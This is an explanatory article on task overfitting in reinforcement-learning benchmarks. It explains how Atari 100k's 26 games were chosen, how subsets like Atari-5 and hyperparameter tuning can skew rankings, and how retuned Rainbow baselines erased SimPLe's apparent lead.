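# Task overfitting in reinforcement-learning benchmarks: telling general progress from agents tuned to particular games

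## What Atari 100k measures and what task overfitting means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed rules. One of the best known, Atari 100k, tests how well a program learns each of 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play. A new method that raises the score may be better at learning in general, but its designers may also have shaped it around those 26 games, often without meaning to. Task overfitting means that a method's gains on the games its designers worked with carry over much less, or not at all, to comparable games they did not work with.

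### Agents, environments, hyperparameters and seeds

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the program it acts in, here an emulated game. At each step the agent receives an observation (the screen), picks an action (a joystick move) and collects a reward (the change in the game's score). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the agent from the algorithm that produces it, using an analogy with laboratory rats. An agent is one rat in a maze. An algorithm with all its settings fixed is a subspecies, whose members share a temperament but still differ individually. The laboratory runs individual rats to learn about the subspecies. In this analogy, task overfitting means breeding a subspecies that is quick in the laboratory's own mazes but ordinary in any other.

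Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses and the agent does not learn. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights of the agent's neural network. Another is the replay ratio, the number of learning updates per step of play. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) uses a replay ratio of 8 for its agent, BBF, compared with 0.25 for DQN, the 2015 agent on which much later work builds. Researchers usually pick such values by trying several and looking at the scores, which is how knowledge of particular games can get into a method that mentions no game by name.

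A seed fixes the random numbers used in one training run. Runs of the same algorithm with different seeds start from different network weights and see different streams of play, so they end with different scores. Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with one simple algorithm on one small maze and found a large gap between the best and the worst. Researchers therefore average scores over several seeds per game. Five seeds are common on Atari 100k, though BBF's published scores average over 50.

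### The Arcade Learning Environment and Atari 100k

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets agents play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built it on an existing emulator and gave every game the same interface: a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, 18 joystick actions, a reward equal to the change in score, and a signal when the game ends. They wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might meet in practice, and made by someone other than the experimenter. Commercial games met the last condition well because their programmers designed them for people rather than for learning algorithms.

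Atari 100k tests agents on 26 ALE games and allows 100,000 steps in each. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced it in 2020 along with SimPLe, an agent that practised inside a world model, a learned simulator of the game. The emulator repeats each action for four frames, so 100,000 steps make 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes of play at 60 frames per second. A new agent learns each game from scratch.

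According to Schwarzer and colleagues, the professional tester who set the human reference scores had about the same two hours of practice as the agents. Many other reinforcement-learning experiments allow far more, and Patterson and colleagues describe the equivalent of 30 days of experience per task as common. Atari 100k therefore measures sample efficiency, which is how well an agent learns from a limited amount of interaction with its environment. An agent that leads on this benchmark can fall behind others when practice is unlimited.

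### The human-normalised score

Raw game scores do not compare. The professional averaged 14.6 points in Pong and 69,571.3 in Private Eye. Papers therefore convert each raw score to a human-normalised score (HNS):

HNS = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

An agent that presses buttons at random gets an HNS of 0, and one that matches the professional gets 1. In Breakout, a brick-breaking game, random play earns 1.7 points, the human reference is 30.5, and BBF averaged 370.6. BBF's HNS is therefore (370.6 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 12.8, meaning it improved on random play almost thirteen times as much as the professional did. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 17 points for its own agent in the same game, an HNS of 0.53. In Private Eye, BBF scored 40.5 points against a random score of 24.9, an HNS of about 0.0002. An agent that plays worse than random gets a negative HNS.

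The two reference scores for each game are fixed. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them and traces them to the DQN work of Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. "Human level" on Atari 100k means the level of a professional under one set of test conditions, and a different human player would change the scale a great deal. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner, who averaged 156 points in Seaquest in games capped at five minutes, whereas the professional reference score is 42,054.7.

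The simplest summary of the whole benchmark is the mean of the 26 HNS values. BBF's mean is 2.247, and Breakout alone contributes 12.8 / 26, or 0.49, more than a fifth of it. Many papers therefore also report summaries that a few very high scores cannot dominate, chiefly the median and the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of all runs.

### Scores in late 2026

The table compares two of the strongest earlier agents with three recent ones. The figures for EfficientZero and BBF come from Schwarzer and colleagues, and those for Simulus and ITC come from *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), which introduced ITC. The last row shows an unnamed agent from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) that averages the value estimates of several networks.

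| Agent | Year | Mean HNS | IQM | Games above human level (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.945 | 1.020 | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 1.045 | 12 |
| Simulus | 2025 | 1.645 | 0.990 | 13 |
| ITC | 2026 | 1.616 | 1.092 | 13 |
| Stabilised Q-learning agent | 2026 | 1.799 | 1.070 | 14 |

ITC has the highest IQM, but BBF, which is three years older, still has the highest mean. ITC is Simulus with one change to the way its world model generates the next frame. That change raised the IQM by a tenth and lowered the mean slightly. The list is not a complete ranking, and many claims to the top score hold only within one family of agents. For example, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art but leaves it out of the comparison, because EfficientZero V2 searches ahead through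 possible moves and the paper's own agent does not.

Compute budgets also differ. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five BBF learners into one agent, which reached an IQM of 0.96 against 0.84 for their BBF baseline. They had only enough compute to run both at a replay ratio of 2.

The best IQM in the table rose by 0.047 between BBF in 2023 and ITC in 2026. A gain that small could easily come from a few well-chosen settings.

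### Three meanings of overfitting

The literature uses the word "overfitting" for three different failures, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

**An agent can memorise one game.** *JEDI* (2026), which presents a world-model agent, points out that all Atari 100k tasks are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. Training and evaluation also use identical layouts. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* contrasts this with Procgen, a benchmark that generates its levels by program, so an agent can train on 200 levels and face new ones in testing. On Atari, an agent could in principle do well by replaying a sequence of moves that once worked. Bellemare and colleagues even tried holding one action for an entire game. In Asterix, the best such action earned 650 points, against 288 for random play and 620 for their human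 beginner. The usual guard against memorisation is sticky actions, an ALE setting that repeats the previous action with 25% probability and so disrupts any memorised sequence.

Overfitting can also mean that a network fits its small store of recorded play too closely. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's network five times wider, its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They attributed the drop to overfitting in this sense, and did not mean that anyone had tuned BBF to a list of games.

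**Task overfitting happens when designers fit a method to a particular set of games.** *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) described the problem early on for this field, calling it "environment overfitting". It credits Emanuel Falkenauer, who wrote about "method overfitting" in 1998, with identifying the problem first. Its extreme example is an "algorithm" that simply contains the best policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must get up a hill. This algorithm will beat every competitor that has to learn the task, but it is useless anywhere else.

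Real cases are milder and, in their view, mostly unintentional. In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, limited data restricts how far a designer can tailor a method. In reinforcement learning, the designer controls the simulator and can try any number of learning rates and network designs on the same environment that will later serve as the test.

Whiteson and colleagues also distinguished fitting from overfitting. Every evaluation represents a wider range of conditions, which they call the target distribution. Fitting a method to that range is good design, even if the method then does badly outside it. Overfitting is fitting the method to the test at the expense of performance across the range. Whether a method has overfitted Atari 100k therefore depends on what its designers claim for it. Tuning a method to those 26 games would be fine if the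 goal were only to play them, but papers usually claim better sample efficiency in general, and the least demanding check of that claim is to test the method on other Atari games.

A test for overfitting should compare a new method's gain over a baseline on its development games (those used to build, tune or select it) with its gain on held-out games, which were used for none of these. The gain is the method's average HNS minus the baseline's. If a method gains 0.30 on its development games, a gain of 0.28 on held-out games would show that the improvement carried over, while a gain of 0.03 would show overfitting. A low absolute score on held-out games is little evidence of overfitting, since those games may be harder for every agent, as Schwarzer and colleagues found when they ran BBF on games outside the 26 in Atari 100k.

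Whiteson and colleagues proposed drawing test environments at random from a stated distribution, and tried this on randomly altered versions of Mountain Car and two similar tasks. They compared an agent that learned the range of its observations while running, an agent with one fixed range wide enough for every variant, and a "cheater" that was given the exact range each time. For each agent, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 sampled environments and tested the best one on 100 new environments. The adaptive agent clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched the cheater. Adapting would have given no advantage in a single known environment, because a designer could look up the range beforehand. They admitted that they had designed the setup to favour the adaptive agent, since their aim was to demonstrate the evaluation method.

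Researchers can't draw new Atari games from a distribution, but they can choose from dozens in the ALE. Bellemare and colleagues cited the 2011 warning when they set out the ALE's evaluation rules. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 that qualified. They wrote that methods should ideally be tested on unseen games only once. One of their five methods, DISCO, which tries to pick out objects on the screen, performed reasonably well on the training games but much worse on the test games. In Asterix, a training game, DISCO scored 755 and the other four methods scored between 860 and 987. In Zaxxon, a test game, DISCO scored 70 and the others scored between 304 and 3,365.

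**A field can overfit a benchmark through years of reuse, even if no single author does anything wrong.** Feigenbaum and colleagues kept nearly all of BBF's published hyperparameters. BBF is itself a modified SR-SPR, which extends SPR, which extends Rainbow. ITC likewise keeps Simulus's settings and adds two of its own. An author who tunes nothing can still inherit settings that earlier authors chose for their scores on the same 26 games. For a method built on earlier ones, a game is properly held out only if the designers of those earlier methods did not use it either.

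### Why uneven scores do not prove task overfitting

Every agent's scores on Atari 100k are uneven, but a method that gains enormously on four games and nothing on the other 22 deserves scrutiny. Such a pattern can have causes other than overfitting. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that Breakout, Boxing and Krull are relatively easy for reinforcement-learning agents, so high scores there are normal. The scale also exaggerates scores on some games because it divides by the professional's margin over random play, which was only 28.8 points in Breakout but nearly 70,000 in Private Eye.

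A general method may also work better on some kinds of games than others. On Procgen, the stabilised Q-learning agent gained most in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot, and little in Heist and Maze, where rewards are rare. Its designers suggest this is because the method stabilises the agent's estimates of future reward but doesn't help it explore. If they are right, the same pattern should appear in games they didn't use to develop the method.

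Gains spread evenly across the 26 games don't rule out task overfitting either, because designers who tuned on all 26 could raise every score and still fail on a new game. Readers can't tell from scores on the development games whether a method is general. That requires testing it on games not used in development. *Short-to-Long* (2026), which tests a way of learning values over long horizons, shows how easily this can be done. It used five Atari games for development and held out the other 52. The method beat its baseline on 40 of the 57 games, so even if all five development games are among those 40, at least 35 of the 52 held-out games improved. The runs were 2.5 million steps long, so this result is for a larger budget than Atari 100k's.

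Runs on new games cost money, so a reviewer does best to start with what the paper already contains. The first checks are how the benchmark's makers chose the 26 games and which games the method's designers tuned on. The reviewer then examines the per-game table, the summary score and its noise, and the differences between groups of games, in that order. The last step is to run the method on games and conditions not used in development, since only those runs can settle whether the progress is general.

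## Find out how the games were chosen

The choice of games can determine which method scores best. Methods differ in which games they learn well, so a list that happens to suit one method raises its summary score even though the method hasn't improved.

### The 26 games of Atari 100k

In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that SimPLe needs less play than two established agents without a world model, PPO, which adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, a 2018 agent that adds several improvements to DQN. Section 6 describes the 26 games as ones that existing algorithms without a world model can solve. A footnote gives the exact rule: for the final evaluation, they "selected games which achieved non-random results using our method or the Rainbow algorithm" with 100,000 interactions.

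"Solve" in the main text suggests strong play, but the footnote requires only a score better than chance. The main text also mentions only existing algorithms, whereas under the footnote a game could qualify through SimPLe's score. So the games were chosen because Rainbow or SimPLe scored better than chance on them within about two hours of play.

Kaiser and colleagues report scores for 36 games in their appendix but kept only 26. They dropped Asteroids, Atlantis, Beam Rider, Bowling, Fishing Derby, Gravitar, Ice Hockey, Name This Game, River Raid and Yars' Revenge. The table compares two of the kept games with five of the dropped ones. SimPLe's scores are averages over five runs.

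| Game | In the 26? | Random | SimPLe, 100k steps | Rainbow, 100k steps | Rainbow, 1M steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Yes | 42.0 | 51.2 | 38.7 | 4,084.6 | 3,035 |
| Private Eye | Yes | 26.6 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 2,336.7 | 69,571 |
| Atlantis | No | 16,492 | 20,992.5 | 17,881.8 | 848,800 | 29,028 |
| Beam Rider | No | 372.1 | 621.6 | 365.6 | 6,945.3 | 16,926 |
| Fishing Derby | No | −93.6 | −90.7 | −91.1 | −23.2 | −39 |
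| River Raid | No | 1,451 | 1,957.8 | 1,904.2 | 7,018.9 | 17,118 |
| Yars' Revenge | No | 3,121.2 | 5,664.3 | 3,649.0 | 8,225.1 | 54,577 |

The footnote gives no threshold for "non-random", and it is hard to infer one from these scores. In River Raid, Rainbow beat random play by 453 points with a standard deviation of 44 between runs, yet the game is not on the list. In Private Eye, which is on the list, neither method got more than 16 points above random play. Other versions of SimPLe may explain part of this, though not why Yars' Revenge is missing. One that practised in shorter sequences averaged 1,334.3 in Private Eye, and another averaged 323.1 in Kangaroo.

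Converting the appendix scores to human-normalized scores (HNS) gives SimPLe a mean of 0.33 on the 26 kept games and 0.04 on the ten dropped ones. Rainbow's means are 0.10 and 0.03. (The appendix lacks a human score for Frostbite, so this calculation uses the standard 4,334.7.) SimPLe would still have led Rainbow on all 36 games, by 0.17, but its lead on the published list is 0.23, so the selection widened the margin by about a third. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues later got much better scores from Rainbow by tuning it, but that is separate from the choice of games.

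The rule excludes learnable games that these two agents did not learn quickly. With a million steps, Rainbow passed the human reference in Fishing Derby, and its score in Atlantis was 29 times the human reference. A new method that mastered either game in 100,000 steps would be an advance in sample efficiency, but its Atari 100k score would not include that result.

Games that demand exploration are also scarce. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues listed seven hard-exploration games, in which rewards are so rare that an agent seldom finds one by chance. Only two of them, Freeway and Private Eye, are among the 26. Gravitar is one of the ten dropped games, and Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Venture do not appear in the SimPLe appendix. The appendix also omits 17 other games from the 57 that researchers usually treat as the full ALE suite.

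The rule can also reflect weaknesses in SimPLe's design. Kaiser and colleagues report that their world model tended to lose very small objects, such as the bullets in Atlantis and Battle Zone. A game with this problem could stay on the list only if Rainbow scored on it or SimPLe scored despite the missing objects.

The rule is reasonable in some ways, because a game in which every agent plays at chance level can't show which agent is better, and each extra game takes computing time. It suits the comparison Kaiser and colleagues wanted to make between SimPLe and Rainbow, but it works less well for a general benchmark, because later methods have different strengths and the list still depends on what two agents could do in 2019.

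### How a subset can reverse a ranking

The same appendix shows how easily a shorter list of games can mislead. SimPLe beat Rainbow on 20 of the 26 games, but Rainbow was ahead on the other six, including Demon Attack, Gopher, Hero and Krull. On those four, Rainbow's mean HNS is 0.44 and SimPLe's is 0.22. A paper that tested only these four games would have found Rainbow scoring twice as high, with the same agents and the same runs. Someone could have chosen them in good faith, since four popular shooters and action games look like a sensible selection.

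Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, deliberately made this kind of comparison between DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of ALE games, and found that which agent scored higher depended on the subset. He computed each agent's IQM on each subset from five seeds per game, and estimated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game.

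Rainbow is a much stronger agent than DQN. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) collected published results in which Rainbow's median score over 56 games is 227 and DQN's is 78, where 100 is the human reference. A poorly chosen subset can therefore hide a large difference. The gaps between recent Atari 100k agents are much smaller, so their rankings should be easier to reverse. Castro's experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often it would happen with subsets that researchers pick for ordinary reasons such as cost.

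Changing even a few games can affect the headline score. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) tests a way of reshaping an agent's rewards on 56 games, with one run each, and reports a median HNS of 1.275. Its main comparison uses only 49 of them, because all five baselines have published scores only for those. Leaving out the other seven, which include several where no agent does well in 10 million steps, changes the headline score by 0.21. The paper discloses this and cites it as a reason for caution when comparing results between papers.

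### Atari-5, a subset chosen by regression

Researchers use subsets mainly because the full suite is expensive. Aitchison and colleagues estimated that one run of Rainbow on all 57 games takes 13,680 GPU hours and costs about $10,700 to $35,800 in rented computing. They wanted a short list of games that would give nearly the same summary score as the full suite, and they used past results to choose it.

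1. They gathered published scores for 116 algorithms, mostly from the website Papers with Code, and kept the 62 that had results for at least 40 games. They removed one game, Surround, because too few algorithms had a score for it.
2. They converted each score to HNS, multiplied it by 100, and took log10(1 + score), counting any score below random play as 0. Without the logarithm, a few games with huge scores would have dominated the fit.
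3. They tried every combination of five games, about 3.8 million in all. For each one they fitted a linear regression, which finds the five weights that best predict an algorithm's median over the full suite from its scores on those five games.
4. They rejected any combination with a negative weight, so that a better score on a game can never lower the total. They also omitted the constant term, so that an agent at random level gets 0.
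5. They compared the remaining combinations by ten-fold cross-validation. This splits the algorithms into ten groups, fits the weights on nine groups, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats until each group has had its turn. The combination with the lowest average error won.

The winning games are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. The resulting formula is:

log10(1 + estimate) = 0.382 B + 0.068 D + 0.311 N + 0.124 P + 0.081 Q

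Each letter stands for the log score from step 2 in the game with that initial. The five games count very unequally. An agent that scores 100, the human reference, in all five gets an estimate of about 85. Doubling its Battle Zone score raises the estimate to about 111, while doubling its Double Dunk score instead raises it only to about 89.

Across the 62 algorithms, Atari-5 explains 98.4% of the variation in the median log score, with a typical error of about 10%. The seven games in the DQN paper explain 75.6%, with an error of about 39%. Name This Game, one of the ten games that Kaiser and colleagues ran and dropped, predicts the median better on its own than those seven do together. A longer version, Atari-10, adds Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid and lowers the error to about 7%.

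Five games can stand in for the rest because scores in many games are correlated across algorithms. The most closely correlated pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have similar rules but different graphics. Regressions on the five games' scores can also predict scores in the individual games of the suite, explaining 71.5% of the variation in log scores. With Atari-10, they explain 80%.

The low cross-validation error is probably due partly to luck, because Aitchison and colleagues used that same error to pick the best of millions of combinations and had only 62 algorithms to fit. They also ran a fairer test, on results from outside the dataset. They searched the papers accepted at the AAAI conference in 2022 and took the first with scores for at least 40 games, including all five in Atari-5. That paper presents an algorithm, C2D, and compares it with Rainbow and two other descendants of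 DQN, C51 and IQN.

| Algorithm | Atari-5 estimate | Median over the full suite | Error | Error after dividing by Rainbow's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 118 | 147 | 19.8% | – |
| C2D | 111 | 133 | 17.0% | 3.5% |
| IQN | 95 | 129 | 26.0% | 7.7% |
| C51 | 96 | 109 | 12.6% | 9.0% |

The errors average 18.9%, nearly twice the figure from cross-validation, and every estimate is too low. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that the C2D paper used different environment settings, since its Rainbow scores are also far below those in their dataset. Dividing every score by Rainbow's cancels much of the shared error and reduces the average error to 6.7%. The ranking stays the same except that C51 and IQN swap places. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the C2D paper would have reached the same findings with Atari-5, namely that C2D beats C51 and IQN and loses to Rainbow.

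That is true of the ranking, but less so of the size of the gains. C2D leads IQN by 4 points (3%) on the full suite but by 16 points (17%) on Atari-5, so a reader who saw only the five-game result would mistake a near tie for a clear improvement. Atari-5 is good enough to separate a strong method from a weak one, but a gain of a few percent on it is weak evidence that a method is better.

### What Atari-5 cannot promise for a new kind of method

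Aitchison and colleagues prove that scores on any subset of games may not reflect a difference between two agents. For example, two agents can have equal scores on the five games even though one is better at a sixth. This matters little with past algorithms, because those that improved on the sixth game usually improved on the five as well, but the next method may not follow that pattern.

Hard-exploration games are the clearest example of games that Atari-5 predicts poorly. Most past algorithms score near random on them, so they had little influence on which games were chosen. A method that only improved exploration might score much higher on Montezuma's Revenge and leave the Atari-5 score almost unchanged. Aitchison and colleagues recommend that researchers who care about exploration test the hard-exploration games separately. Skiing is also awkward because it gives no reward until the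 run ends, and its scores tend to fall as scores in Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid rise.

Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem, because the held-out algorithms come from the same collection as those used to fit the weights. That collection includes several configurations of some algorithms and many variants of DQN, so a held-out algorithm may closely resemble one in the other nine groups. The error therefore measures how well Atari-5 works for methods like those already in the collection.

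The 62 algorithms also include none of the agents built for Atari 100k's budget of 100,000 steps (about two hours of play), such as SimPLe or SPR. Aitchison and colleagues argue that the variety in their data makes Atari-5 robust to the length of training. They may be right, but they didn't test it on so short a budget. Readers also can't calculate an Atari-5 score from an Atari 100k table, because the two benchmarks share only Battle Zone and Q*bert.

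Tuning on a short public list also takes little compute. Aitchison and colleagues offered a second set of three games, Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge, for development, so that researchers could keep Atari-5 for the final result. This protects the result only if researchers don't tune on Atari-5.

### Questions to ask of any subset

A list of games is more trustworthy if it comes from people with no stake in the new method. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), which studies how to store an agent's past experience in less memory, uses the five Atari-5 games plus seven chosen for the paper. It gives a reason for each of the seven, such as sparse and delayed rewards for Pong and abrupt changes of sector for Beam Rider, but doesn't explain why dozens of other games were left out. Five of the seven also appear in the DQN paper's list, so habit may have influenced the choice. In a case like this, a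 reader can average the results for the borrowed and hand-picked games separately and see whether the gain is similar in both groups.

**When did the researchers choose the games?** Kaiser and colleagues settled on the 26 games of Atari 100k after seeing results on at least 36. The list has been fixed for everyone who has used the benchmark since, so they can't quietly drop a game on which their agent scored badly, as they could if each paper picked its own subset. But designers have also known exactly which games to prepare for since 2019. Games dropped between papers also need explaining. For example, the A3C agent's 2016 paper used five of DQN's seven games and left out Enduro and Seaquest.

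The games a paper uses may not match its stated selection rule. *MHWA* (2026), which presents a world model trained on several games at once, uses six games for its ablations, intended as a balanced mix of difficulty levels and numbers of available actions. By the paper's own labels, three are easy and three are medium, although the training set includes a hard game, Atlantis. The ablations therefore show which components help on easy and medium games, but not which help on hard ones.

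Choosing games by their results matters most when the results come from the method being tested, as they did for SimPLe. Aitchison and colleagues used only results from earlier algorithms, so they could not have deliberately favoured a particular new method. *AtariBench* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, ignored reinforcement-learning scores and chose 20 games for the kinds of motion they show, how easy they are to interpret over a short stretch of play, and their variety. Its comparison with reinforcement-learning agents covered only the 16 games for which someone had already released a trained agent, and those agents came first in 14. Choosing games by whether a trained agent is available is more neutral than choosing them by performance, but people may be more willing to release agents that play well.

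When a paper leaves any of these questions open, the most useful data to request are the scores for every game the researchers ran, including the ones they left out. Kaiser and colleagues published theirs, which is the only reason anyone can measure how their selection affected the result.

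## Find out what the method was tuned on

The 26 games of Atari 100k have been public since 2019, so designers can test ideas on the same games later used to score their method. They learn a little about those games from each trial, so their final settings may fit the games closely even if they didn't intend it.

### How tuning fits a method to its test games

When a designer tries several settings and keeps the best scorer, part of the winner's lead is usually luck. Suppose a designer tries 20 equally good settings, and chance shifts each measured IQM with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 20 will score about 0.056 above their average, which is more than the best IQM rose between BBF in 2023 and ITC in 2026. Running the winner again with new seeds would remove this lead.

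Rerunning an agent on the same tasks with new random seeds does not remove or reveal a fit to those tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a simulated car whose designers tuned its settings for perpendicular parking. The settings also worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, larger stores of past experience, larger batches and longer training.

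Design choices that nobody calls tuning can have the same effect. Kaiser and colleagues compared seven versions of SimPLe, with different world models and different lengths of simulated play, averaging five runs per game for each version. The version they made the default had the best score in 10 games and at least the median score in 21. They also set how randomly the trained agent picks its actions to the level that worked best in most cases. One early world model had a weight that needed a different value in each game, which was part of why they replaced it. They stress that they adjusted nothing for individual games, and each of these choices is reasonable. But they used Atari scores to make all of them, so the choices fitted SimPLe more closely to Atari.

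This matters most in a comparison where the baseline did not get the same attention.

### How retuning Rainbow erased SimPLe's lead

Rainbow's published settings were meant for 50 million steps per game, 500 times the Atari 100k budget. Kaiser and colleagues looked for better ones to make their comparison more reliable. They listed values for five hyperparameters, giving 96 possible combinations, and trained five agents per combination on one game, Pong, for a million steps. They kept the combination with the highest average score. The best value they report for one of the five hyperparameters, 8,000, is not among the values they list, so the paper contains an error. They left PPO, their other baseline, at its standard settings.

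The winning settings suited a million steps much better than 100,000. Rainbow played 20,000 steps before it began to learn, which is 2% of a million steps but 20% of 100,000. On Pong, where the maximum score is 21, it averaged 20.6 after a million steps but −19.5 after 100,000, close to the −20.4 of random play. SimPLe beat this version of Rainbow on 20 of the 26 games.

A few months after SimPLe's first preprint, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, questioned whether the world model was responsible for the lead. Rainbow stores its past play in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. They argued that this buffer already works as a perfect model of everything the agent has seen. A learned model that only generates imagined steps from those same situations should therefore not do better. To test this, they made three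 changes to Rainbow:

- It updated its network after every step instead of every fourth step.
- It began learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.
- It learned from rewards summed over 20 steps instead of 3.

Data-efficient Rainbow, now usually shortened to DER, matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It also scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. Its developers wrote that they had not tried to tune it exhaustively.

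In *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, Kielak (2020) attributed the difference to the number of updates. SimPLe's agent practised on 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, so it had far more chances to learn from each real step. Kielak gave Rainbow eight updates per step, shortened two other schedules to suit the small budget, and called the agent OTRainbow, for "overtrained". It beat Kaiser and colleagues' Rainbow on all 26 games, and against SimPLe it won 13 and lost 13. Training OTRainbow took less than a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

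| Version of Rainbow | Settings chosen for | Steps before learning starts | Updates per step | Updates within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | 1 million steps, on Pong | 20,000 | 1/4 | 20,000 |
| DER | 100,000 steps | 1,600 | 1 | about 98,000 |
| OTRainbow | 100,000 steps | 20,000 | 8 | 640,000 |

In the revised SimPLe paper, Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge both results. They write that Rainbow can do better with tuning, and that each retuned version beats SimPLe on 13 games and loses on the other 13. DER's number of wins fell from 17 because SimPLe's scores had improved since the first preprint. The abstract still states that SimPLe outperforms the best agents without a world model in most games, so someone who reads only the abstract will miss the correction.

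Kielak concluded that SimPLe's gains came from the extra updates and not from the world model, but the scores support only the weaker claim that the world model did not give SimPLe a clear overall lead. Using the reference scores in the SimPLe appendix, OTRainbow has a mean human-normalized score of 0.27, compared with 0.33 for SimPLe and 0.10 for the original baseline. Retuning closed about seven-tenths of the gap in the mean, and Kielak reports that OTRainbow's median is more than 10 percentage points higher than SimPLe's. The world model may well have helped in some games, since the two agents are good at different ones. SimPLe scored 62,584 in Crazy Climber against OTRainbow's 21,328, while OTRainbow scored 6,459 in Hero against SimPLe's 2,657.

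The original comparison set SimPLe, developed at 100,000 steps on many games, against a Rainbow baseline tuned at a million steps on one game. SimPLe's lead therefore reflected both the difference between the methods and the difference in tuning. A Rainbow agent that does not start learning until a fifth of its training steps have passed is weak on every game, so SimPLe's lead would probably have carried over to held-out games. Testing on those games would not have revealed the problem, so a reviewer has to check the baseline's tuning separately.

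### Which settings transfer

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this question on Atari 100k, *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested two agents developed for the benchmark: DER and DrQ(ε), a descendant of DQN that trains on randomly altered copies of the game screens. They varied 12 hyperparameters on all 26 games with five seeds each, about 108,000 training runs. They trained at two budgets, the usual 100,000 steps and 10 million steps (40 million frames).

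They wanted to know whether the best value of a hyperparameter in one situation is still the best in another. To measure this they defined the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score:

1. In each situation, rank the values of the hyperparameter by final score. Values whose confidence intervals overlap share an averaged rank, so that noise does not decide the order.
2. For each value, subtract its best rank from its worst rank across the situations, and divide by the number of values minus one.
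3. Average the results over all the values.

A score of 0 means that the ranking never changes. A high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning whenever the situation changes. Suppose a researcher tries three learning rates in two games, and the ranking in the second game is the reverse of the first:

| Learning rate | Rank in game A | Rank in game B | Difference | Difference / (3 − 1) |
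|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The THC score is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 2/3. Even a complete reversal does not give a score of 1 here, because the medium rate stays in second place.

The best settings mostly transferred between the two agents. Every THC score was below 0.5, and scores tended to be lower at 100,000 steps than at 10 million. The transfer is unsurprising because both agents are forms of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action.

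Between the two budgets, the best settings mostly did not transfer, and several reversed:

| Hyperparameter | At 100,000 steps | At 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between updates | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 does much better than 1 |
| Steps of reward summed in each update | About 10 is best | Lower values are best, down to 1 for DER |
| Width of the image-processing layers | A quarter of the usual width is worst | A quarter of the usual width is best |
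| Layer normalisation in the later layers | Worse than no normalisation | Best option |
| Adam's ε | Best below 0.00015 | Best at 0.015 |

Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, uses a small constant, ε, to prevent division by numbers close to zero. Few researchers would think to tune ε, yet its best value rose about a hundredfold. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that one could call Rainbow overtuned to its original benchmark of 200 million frames and DER overtuned to Atari 100k.

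The best settings also changed from game to game. With DrQ(ε) at the larger budget, a batch size of 4, meaning the agent learns from four stored steps in each update, was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and worst in nearly every other game. With DER, a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the agent value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, was best in 12 games and worst in Private Eye. The most extreme case was Gopher, where changing DER from 10-step to 1-step rewards multiplied the score by about 28, and changing its batch size from 32 to 4 multiplied it by about 4.5.

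If the best settings differ this much between games, a setting tuned on all 26 is a compromise that depends on which games were chosen. A list with more games like Gopher would favour smaller batches. Designers face the same problem on a smaller scale when they tune on three to five games and then report results on the full suite, a common practice that Obando-Ceron and colleagues criticise.

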